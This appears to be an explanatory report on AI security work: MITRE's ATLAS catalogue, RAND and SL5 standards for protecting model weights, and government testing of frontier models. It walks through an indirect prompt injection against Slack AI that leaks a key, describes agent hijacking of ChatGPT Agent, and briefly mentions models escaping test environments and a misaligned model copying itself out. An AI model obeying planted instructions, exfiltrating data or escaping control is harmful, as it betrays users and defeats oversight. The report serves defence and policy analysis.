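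*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project phase that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These additions make up about a quarter of the techniques and sub-techniques in the mid-2026 catalogue and about a third of the case studies. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. ATT&CK gets a major new version only twice a year, which would be slow for a field in which a new kind of product can spread in weeks.

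The project created the Rapid Response Report for urgent cases. The first was probably the February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's staff translated reported incidents into ATLAS techniques and drew each attack as a sequence of steps. They then looked for the techniques on which attackers rely, which *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls chokepoints. If four attacks pass through the same step, a defender who blocks that step stops all four. Identifying chokepoints is therefore more useful than listing techniques, because it suggests what to fix first.

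Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for this phase. Five are banks, and others include Siemens, Verizon, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Microsoft is the only one that develops frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are not on the list.

The membership seems to have shaped the catalogue. Most members buy AI systems and connect them to their own data, so they worry about what an attacker could do with a chatbot or an agent. All fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, with help from the agent-security firm Zenity, concern language-model applications and the data and tools connected to them. These techniques also matter to frontier developers, who run agents internally. But no listed member except Microsoft has much reason to pay for research on how a foreign intelligence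 service would steal a frontier model's weights.

### A prompt injection from incident to test

Slack AI answers employees' questions using their company's Slack messages. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that anyone with an ordinary account in a company's Slack could plant an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague asked the assistant about a password-like key stored in a private channel, the assistant also found the planted message and followed it. Its answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it.

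An analyst turns this into a case study by splitting it into steps and matching each step to a technique. The attacker puts text where the assistant will retrieve it. The assistant treats the text as a command, which is indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant. The assistant then fetches a credential from the company's messages, and the link carries it out of the company. If a step has no entry, MITRE may write one. In the September 2025 release, MITRE added an entry for harvesting credentials from a chatbot's document store.

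The analyst then links each technique to mitigations. Mitigations for this attack include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on what an assistant may do after reading untrusted text, and logs for reconstructing the attack. A defender can stop this particular theft without solving prompt injection by preventing the assistant from displaying links to unknown websites. The model may still follow the planted message, but the attacker has no easy way to get the key.

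The defender then has to check that the mitigation works on their own system. One way is emulation, which means safely repeating a known attack to test a defence. MITRE's free emulation software, Caldera, runs a chain of attack steps automatically and records which ones succeed. In 2023, MITRE and Microsoft built Arsenal, a Caldera plugin for attacks on machine learning. The Secure AI project has since written scenarios for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code uses Ansible, a common tool for setting up computers automatically, and lets the tester choose which model runs behind the chatbot. Cunningham and Dotter explain that, in May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera but had not yet done either.

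A tester might set up a copy of the company's chatbot, hide a made-up key in its documents, plant the hostile message and ask ordinary questions. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat the attack. Suppose the key leaks in 40 of 100 runs without a filter and in none of 100 with it. The filter helps, but no leaks in 100 runs is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true leak rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 50 times would have roughly a 78% chance of getting the key at least once.

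Even this is optimistic, because the test replays one known attack, while a real attacker would reword the message after each failure. A good result is useful because it shows that the defence stops last year's method, but it is far from showing that the chatbot is safe.

Competitions may help find weaknesses that a replay misses. MITRE and NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, plan to hold the first AI Breach Challenge in Arlington, Virginia, on 16 and 17 December 2026. Contestants will look for weaknesses in an AI agent that handles email, according to 日本時事新聞's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026).

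### Sharing incidents in confidence

Public case studies probably overrepresent demonstrations by researchers, who, like PromptArmor, want people to read about their work. A company whose own chatbot has leaked customer records usually doesn't want publicity. In October 2024 MITRE and more than fifteen companies launched AI Incident Sharing to collect reports of incidents that victims don't make public. MITRE announced the scheme as a way to allow "rapid and protected sharing" of information about attacks or accidents involving AI systems. Organisations submit reports, and a group of trusted contributors receives the data in anonymised form. MITRE already operates a similar exchange for aviation safety, where airlines pool data on near misses.

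The incident scheme also covers accidents, which matters for frontier developers because there may be no outside attacker when a model escapes from a test environment, as several did in the summer of 2026. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what adversaries do, so an escape fits them awkwardly, but a developer could still report one through the scheme. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might not protect the whole report, since an account of a failed experiment would contain much more than threat indicators.

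The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much companies use the scheme. The sixteen members contribute money to the wider project, which is a modest sign that they find it worthwhile. But the scheme has the same free-rider problem as older exchanges, and a frontier developer has more to lose than most companies if a report leaks. So few companies could have written such a report that readers may be able to identify the developer even with its name removed.

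### Measuring what a model could do for an attacker

MITRE also studies models as possible attackers. In February 2025 its researchers published OCCULT, a method for designing tests of how much a language model could help with offensive cyber operations. Many earlier tests were capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the model either finds a hidden string or fails. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) notes in its summary of OCCULT that such all-or-nothing tests miss much of what threatens real infrastructure. For example, a model that fails the puzzle might still save a human attacker days of work.

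OCCULT requires the designer of a test to specify which part of an attack the test covers, usually in ATT&CK's terms, and what kind of reasoning it demands. The designer must also specify whether the attacker would use the model as an adviser, as a partner that shares the work, or as an autonomous operator. This makes it harder to present a high score on trivia as evidence that a model could run an intrusion.

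The researchers built three trial benchmarks. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about attackers' techniques in realistic situations. In the second, the model receives data about a company's accounts and computers and must find routes to administrator privileges, a task attackers normally do with a program called BloodHound. In the third, the model acts as an attacker inside CyberLayer, MITRE's network simulation.

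DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was the first model to answer more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In the simulation, newer models from Meta and the French company Mistral did much better than earlier ones. The researchers concluded that the risk of attackers using AI to scale up realistic operations had grown significantly.

These results are for models from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The method remains more useful, but its main weakness is that it measures only the model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a proper risk assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt the model for a given task and how much damage they could then do. Even an excellent answer adds little risk if criminals can already do the same job with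 a free tool such as BloodHound.

### Contact with frontier developers

Apart from Microsoft's long involvement, little is public about direct work between MITRE and the frontier developers in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic gave the clearest sign of contact in June 2026. It had mapped a year of malicious use of its models to ATT&CK, and it reported that it was "in active conversations with MITRE" about AI-specific behaviour that the catalogue didn't cover (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*).

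MITRE had already begun to fill the gap. The April 2026 version of ATT&CK added an AI-orchestrated campaign and a technique called "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. The October version added more AI techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It is unclear how much the conversations with Anthropic contributed.

The developers use MITRE's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, notes that companies often use ATT&CK to set out how an attacker might exploit a model. Meta built part of its public CyberSecEval tests on ATT&CK's categories. But both examples concern misuse of a model against other people. ATLAS, which covers attacks on the model itself, would benefit from more contributions than the developers have publicly made.

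There may be innocent reasons for this. A developer can propose a technique through the ATLAS website without joining the Center, and it may have shared information with MITRE in confidence. It may also think its own security team knows more than the catalogue contains. That could well be true of a large developer, but then its knowledge isn't getting to smaller companies, or to the suppliers through which an attacker might reach the developer.

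### What a catalogue cannot show

A catalogue of known methods will always be incomplete, and attackers can read it too. MITRE responds mostly by publishing quickly. It issues monthly releases and rapid reports, and its "feasible" label lets it list a method before anyone has used it in a crime. This helps with methods that researchers publish. But a state that found a new way to tamper with training data would keep it secret, so faster releases would not get it into the catalogue.

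The number of techniques in an attack also doesn't show how dangerous it is. In Anthropic's data, the most dangerous attacker used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk ones. That attacker stood out for using an AI agent to join the steps together. Flow diagrams like those in the OpenClaw investigation come closer to capturing this than a table does, but they still don't show how fast an attacker carried out the steps or with how little human help.

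The most common misuse of these catalogues is probably the coverage chart. A security team colours a technique green if it has any detection rule for it, then shows its managers a mostly green chart. But the rule may catch only one of twenty ways to carry out the technique. MITRE's own researchers have made this criticism. One of the studies described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* examined 144 detection rules and found that a mapping to ATT&CK alone doesn't show a rule's depth or quality. Another used the methods of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, to show that high coverage can hide gaps.

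MITRE has responded by making the defensive half of ATT&CK more specific. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that version 18, from October 2025, introduced structured detection strategies. Version 20 has 703 of them for business networks. ATLAS is much further behind, with 35 mitigations for 101 techniques. A link between a mitigation and a technique means that someone competent expects the mitigation to help, but it doesn't include a measured success rate. The emulation code could eventually supply one if enough organisations ran it and published their results.

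Updates also create work for users. In April 2026 MITRE split one of ATT&CK's best-known tactics, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Any company that had organised its rules or reports around the old tactic had to revise them. Bergeron and Robbins point out that mappings and other tools are usually tied to the version current when they were made, so they go out of date. The Center now maintains software that shows users what has changed.

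MITRE's vocabulary is one of several. NIST publishes its own taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a new draft in November 2026, and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, has its own lists of AI risks. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, which is helpful because the field has no common vocabulary.

### Dependence on federal contracts

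MITRE also runs the CVE list, which CISA pays for. The list gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. On 15 April 2025, MITRE told the list's board that the contract would expire the next day and that new entries might stop. Security companies and governments around the world rely on these numbers, and many had never considered that one American contract paid for them. Just before the money ran out, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by eleven months.

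That same spring MITRE announced 442 layoffs in Virginia after the government cancelled some of its other contracts. This is awkward for MITRE because its value to companies depends partly on its stability and independence. An agency can damage a catalogue by letting a contract lapse, even if it never interferes with the content.

The scare led to proposals for deeper reform, which continued into 2026. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, responded to NIST's request for ideas on its own vulnerability database with four structural changes to rebuild the system around the CVE list. For ATT&CK, MITRE set up an independent advisory council in February 2026 to support the catalogue's "long-term sustainability" (MITRE, 2026), though advice alone doesn't pay the staff.

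ATLAS is somewhat better protected against a loss of federal money, because the Center's members pay for much of its new content. The existing entries would survive because anyone can download the data. The monthly updates would depend even more on the banks and security companies that fund Secure AI, and the catalogue would probably focus even more on their chatbots and agents. Frontier developers could change that focus fairly cheaply by joining them.

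## What AI companies cannot do alone, 2024 to 2026

A well-funded AI developer can hire good engineers, buy commercial security products and download MITRE's catalogues for free, but it is less clear whether it could then keep its model weights from a foreign intelligence service. RAND tried to answer that question in *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024), and much of the later work on the subject, including some of the companies' own policies, uses the report's terms.

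### RAND's attackers and security levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Most of the others came from national security agencies and the security industry. The researchers used the interviews and published accounts of past break-ins to list 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Security engineers would recognise most of them, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking someone into revealing a password. Ordinary companies seldom face others, such as armed break-ins or the reconstruction of data from signals a computer gives off.

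The researchers listed an attack method if they found a real case of it. They also listed a few based on expert judgment, either because most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely or because several knew of cases that had never become public.

RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their resources. The experts estimated how likely each class would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Eight of the 38 methods looked infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

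A security level is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for several independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights:

| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Not specified |
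| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professionals, and capable groups that make only a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first | 8 |

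Strength in one area of security doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its model weights stolen if someone leaves a second copy on a poorly guarded server, or if an engineer with access takes a bribe.

The lower levels are more reliable than the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement is hard to settle by experiment because the states concerned don't publish their failures.

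### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. One reason is that SL5 conflicts with how AI companies make money. It keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving customers, who reach it over the internet. To serve them at SL5, engineers would first have to develop specialised hardware that lets a model answer questions but can't release its weights.

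The attackers also have advantages that a company can't see. A capable state keeps a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Once it has paid to develop an attack, reusing it costs little, so the usual estimate of a break-in's cost overstates how safe the target is. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that bases its defences on published incidents will therefore prepare for attackers less capable than these states.

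RAND's study covered only what companies can do themselves. The fullest account of where they may need government comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. This and related work suggest that companies lack five kinds of capacity, and money buys much more of some than of others.

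### What money can and cannot buy

**Knowledge of foreign operations.** A company can subscribe to commercial threat intelligence and hire former intelligence officers, but it cannot buy access to this week's intercepted communications. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, recommends that American intelligence agencies collect intelligence specifically on threats to AI systems, issue regular and emergency reports, and speed up security clearances for key staff. This might help less than it appears to, since the companies in the Pentagon's 2011 pilot already knew much of what the NSA kept secret. It would probably be more valuable for a company to learn that a particular foreign agency has started to target it, and the NSA could share that without releasing any technical indicators.

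Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting AI company staff according to five levels of job sensitivity. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that Americans complete for a government clearance. For the two most sensitive levels, investigators would also interview the applicant and referees. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months for ordinary staff and every 13 months for the people who look after the model weights.

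Companies can hire thorough investigators to screen candidates, but those investigators can use only the sources that private firms may lawfully consult, which exclude intelligence agencies' files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff, and it is unclear how to screen foreign employees to the same standard. Thiergart and colleagues call their screening scheme the best feasible private approximation of government clearance, and say that companies may need classified contracts, information from government or new laws to do better. The nuclear industry provides a precedent, since federal rules already govern how it screens staff.

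**Secure buildings.** Computers leak information through electromagnetic signals, and a well-equipped spy outside the building may be able to read them. The draft standard follows the American rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. These rules require shielded walls, filtered power and double-door entrances, and forbid windows except where safety codes demand them. The racks that hold the most capable models need their own shielding, which must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

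A rich company can buy nearly all of this, but not official accreditation, so the draft lets the company's own security chief certify the site. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An inspector who knows how foreign intelligence services have defeated the security of such buildings would surely notice more than a security chief working from the published specification.

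**Trusted hardware.** The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even after an intruder has taken over the computer around them. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers don't claim that their commercial designs resist someone with physical access. Money can help, but chipmakers have to add these features to their designs years before production, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late.

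Some equipment isn't for sale to private buyers. Only government contractors can use the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government obtains chips from vetted manufacturers, or buy the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic. In place of the certified devices, the draft calls for two commercial encryptors from different suppliers, placed one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the link.

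**Deterrence and disruption.** A company can sue a thief or close the thief's account, but it can't impose sanctions, expel diplomats or break into the attacker's network to wipe the stolen file. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI as the most important priority. Several of the report's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could enlarge its market. Irregular doesn't sell deterrence, so this ranking is less open to suspicion than the high score for top-tier red-teaming specifications.

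The ranking shows that deterrence is important, but not that it would work. States have long spied on each other's technology, and the United States does a lot of hacking itself. RAND cites a report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It is hard to threaten serious punishment for something that most capable governments do. Sabotage may be easier to deter than theft, because fewer governments would defend it as normal.

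### What the SL5 standard would require

The Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to adopt it now. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Its 43 controls fall into ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Nearly all of them come from NIST's catalogue of security controls for government systems, with extra instructions for AI. This kind of adaptation, called a control overlay, saves effort for companies that already follow the catalogue.

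In this design, researchers work on a network that may join several sites but has no connection to the internet. The network contains "weight enclaves", small isolated areas that hold the protected models. Only software that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and programmers can't write and run code there interactively. Two people must approve each sensitive operation on the weights.

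The most important protection is probably a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Frontier models are so large that the limit can block theft while still letting out ordinary answers. As a hypothetical example, if the weights filled 2 terabytes and the hardware released no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights out would take about 231 days, even if nobody noticed. The same connection could carry around 16,000 words of English a second, which would be enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

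This is why Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a customer whose models have nearly automated AI research. Such a company would get more of its value from using its best model internally, so it would lose less by cutting off public access. It would also face a new kind of insider, since a misaligned model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Many of the defences against spies would also work against the model, though the first draft has no measures specifically for it.

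Government help would not solve every problem described in the draft. A model in an enclave still needs data from outside, and an attacker could hide instructions or poisoned examples in it. The draft requires companies to hold incoming data in a separate area, scan it automatically and have people examine what the scanner flags. But according to the draft, even the best available detectors don't stop sophisticated attackers. Training across several sites may also become impractical. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives.

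The Task Force consulted people who would have to follow these rules. Its draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. No company has publicly promised to implement the draft. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, predicts on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that companies will by default automate AI research before they reach SL5.

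### Two narrower problems

Engineers can reach SL5 more easily in a data center that only runs finished models. Training requires thousands of chips and constant software changes, while a finished model can run on fixed software with few connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for such a site. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and passes data between them through diodes, which physically allow traffic in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components as simple as possible and prove mathematically that they behave as specified.

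RAND believes that builders could start on the site today with proven technologies. This claim is much narrower than a reversal of its 2024 verdict, because the site's limited connections and fixed software would make it unsuitable for most commercial uses. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next steps it proposes are detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is still untested in a real building.

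Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. Someone who knows an important training trick can reveal it in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data does not prevent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2024 report's method to this problem. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and defines five insight security levels, again matched to five classes of attacker.

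Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. The lower security levels mostly extend normal business security, and the middle one adds formal classification and separate networks. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated offices, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and might require government support. They could also damage research more than any theft would, because researchers can't easily improve ideas they can't discuss with colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which ideas, if any, justify these measures.

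### The proposed national sprint

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has proposed that the White House coordinate a two- to three-year programme to make SL5 possible. Nevo gives agencies specific jobs:

- **Software:** the NSA and CISA would give AI companies better methods for auditing code, and DARPA would develop tools that rewrite insecure programs or prove them correct.
- **Hardware:** DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund tamper-resistant components, while the Commerce Department mapped the supply chain down to shipping routes.
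- **Staff:** CISA would design screening with the defence agency that handles security clearances.
- **Buildings:** CAISI and the defence and energy departments would study feasibility. The two departments would then run small pilots and, if those succeeded, lead the construction of full-scale sites.
- **Testing:** the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed flaws, physical intrusion and insider passwords.

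The quarterly attacks may be the best idea on this list. Commercial red teams can't lawfully use a state's secret tools, so a company has no other way to find out how well it would withstand them. The full-scale buildings would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own them and run them with help from private partners, as it does with the national laboratories.

The plan relies heavily on agencies that have other responsibilities. CISA, which appears in it repeatedly, has since lost staff and money. Nevo says that each measure would be worthwhile by itself, which matters because an interagency programme of this size could easily lose momentum before the first pilot opened.

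### What the companies concede

Anthropic has been the most explicit about its limits. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to having stricter safeguards in place before training or releasing more dangerous models. On 24 February 2026, it separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic (2026) explained that stronger safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND's conclusion about SL5 as an example.

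The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate research in sensitive fields, including AI. For models that could automate research, Anthropic's own plan doesn't promise SL4, but it does promise ambitious security research projects and complete logs of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of spying or sabotage.

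Anthropic declined to promise SL4 alone, and its citation of RAND doesn't fully explain why. RAND wrote that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. SL4 is expensive, with specialised hardware and four independent layers of defence, but RAND didn't call it impossible for a company. Anthropic's other argument is a better explanation: it fears that a careful developer that slows down will fall behind less careful ones.

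In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They point out that the old promises were weaker than they looked, since a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. They add that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be lobbying harder for regulation.

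Google and OpenAI have said less about what they need from others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including these two, and treats protection of model weights as a standard component. The strength of that protection varies a lot. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework called for only SL2, which criminals and insiders can defeat, when a model could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo found no commitment to concrete security measures in OpenAI's 2025 framework, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these findings may not reflect their current commitments.

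### What levels companies reach today

No frontier company has published an independent audit against RAND's scale, so the best evidence is informed opinion. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 to SL3. These estimates roughly agree, but the people who make them talk to each other, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

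Anthropic has described measures that belong at about SL3, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. In May 2025, however, it changed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the threats it covers. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, though perhaps not the most skilled ones. Government vetting would be most useful for the insiders that Anthropic's standard excludes.

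Known break-ins are weaker evidence. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the group that reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a contractor's access. Both cases suggest companies still have trouble with fairly ordinary attackers. Neither involved theft of model weights, which companies may guard much more closely than their internal messages.

### Why a firm may spend too little

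A company whose model weights are stolen suffers only part of the damage. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in an AI system so it can exploit them in a future war. The backdoors would not affect the developer's profits until the war began.

In this invented example, a security programme costs a company $300 million and reduces the chance of model theft from 10% to 4%. A theft would cost the company $4 billion in lost business and the rest of the country another $16 billion, for example through attacks using the stolen model.

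- For the company, the programme is worth 6% of $4 billion, or $240 million. It costs $300 million, so the company loses $60 million by buying it.
- For the country, the programme is worth 6% of $20 billion, or $1.2 billion. After the cost, the country gains $900 million.

A subsidy of slightly more than $60 million would change the company's decision. Competition makes the problem worse. If the programme also delays the company's next model, and it loses $500 million in profit to domestic rivals, the company is $560 million worse off. The country loses little from the lost profit, because the rivals gain it. If every developer had to run the same programme, no domestic rival could take advantage of the delay, and the company's loss would return to about $60 million. This is the case for common rules, and the EU's code of practice already expects every developer it covers to provide some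 protection for its weights.

One careful company can't solve the problem alone, because a thief who fails to steal its model may steal a similar one from a competitor. In the example, if that happened half the time, the country's net gain would fall from $900 million to $300 million. Real figures would be very uncertain, especially the cost to the rest of the country, but the gap between private and public benefit doesn't depend on precise estimates.

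### Objections and replies

Many researchers would object that strict security slows their work. RAND found that the measures that reduced productivity the most were also the most controversial. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead.

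Nevo and the Task Force reply that companies should prepare now and decide later. Having a secure building available doesn't oblige anyone to work in it, which is a good answer to the charge that preparation itself would slow research. But someone must pay for the buildings and chips years in advance, and the company would have to switch on the restrictions just as its models were starting to automate research, when a delay would do it the most harm. A government that pays for these preparations would be wise to agree beforehand on what would trigger their use.

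The worry about state control is harder to answer. A government that owns the only building where a company can safely run its best model has great power over that company. Government vetting could let officials decide whom the company hires, and would probably exclude some foreign researchers. Quarterly attacks by the NSA and the CIA would teach those agencies in detail how to break in. RAND itself warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state powers against domestic targets.

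Some kinds of help carry much less of this risk than others. A company can still ignore the government after receiving a warning or buying an NSA-certified encryptor, but not after moving into a government-owned data centre. It would therefore make sense to start with intelligence, equipment and accreditation, and to leave government ownership for cases where nothing else works. But a state may demand control of a model it considers vital to its security, whether or not it has helped to protect that model.

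Critics of the AI companies say that some could afford far more security than they have. Google and Meta each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, largely on data centres, so cost alone can't explain a failure to reach SL3, or perhaps SL4. Nothing in RAND's account of SL3 requires a secret that only government holds. The usual reply is that the first company to spend more puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. That may justify waiting for common rules before accepting the most disruptive restrictions, but it is a weak reason to postpone cheap measures such as removing spare copies of the weights or cutting unnecessary access to them.

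## Government testing of companies' models and safeguards, 2024 to 2026

Government researchers have tested AI companies' models and safeguards since 2024. Outsiders therefore know more about these than about how well the companies protect their model weights, which can only be estimated from outside. The companies take part in the tests voluntarily. They get a team of specialist attackers to look for weaknesses, and the government learns what a model can do, sometimes before its public release.

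### The agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. Each company promised access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute would work with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and UK AISI lists their first joint tests as Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

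On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's two older agreements continue on updated terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. It had signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. Testing the modified versions also gives a better idea of what a thief would gain by stealing the model, since the thief could remove the refusals.

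Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the three companies' models will be tested in classified environments, but NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. Classified environments allow tests that are too sensitive to run elsewhere. For example, if the NSA knows of a flaw that a software maker doesn't, it might want to test whether a model can find the flaw, but it could hardly do so on a server where the model developer's staff can read the prompt. The NSA's classified benchmark, which came with the June 2026 executive order, serves a similar purpose.

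CAISI leads unclassified tests, so the classified ones presumably depend on other agencies. The agencies already meet through a task force that CAISI convenes, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members are experts from across government who give CAISI regular feedback, and government evaluators from outside CAISI can take part in the tests. This gives CAISI access to specialists it would struggle to hire.

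CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is hard to interpret. NIST uses the figure for the kind of work the agreements cover, which includes testing before and after release and other research, and doesn't break it down by company, subject or length. The total therefore doesn't show how many evaluations were quick checks and how many were projects like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025, which would be worth much more.

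### The joint tests of 2025

Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The government bodies' own statements, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, mostly refer readers to the companies' posts. The details therefore come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. They admitted to some serious weaknesses, which makes their accounts easier to believe.

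OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI's team had studied an early version and later attacked the released one. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and to impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in.

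The testers at first thought the flaws were useless because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection aimed at an agent. The full attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. A team that knew only conventional software security might well have dismissed the flaws, so the mix of skills seems to have mattered.

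UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also exempted the testers' accounts from bans and switched off individual defences so the testers could attack one layer at a time. The teams met roughly once a week.

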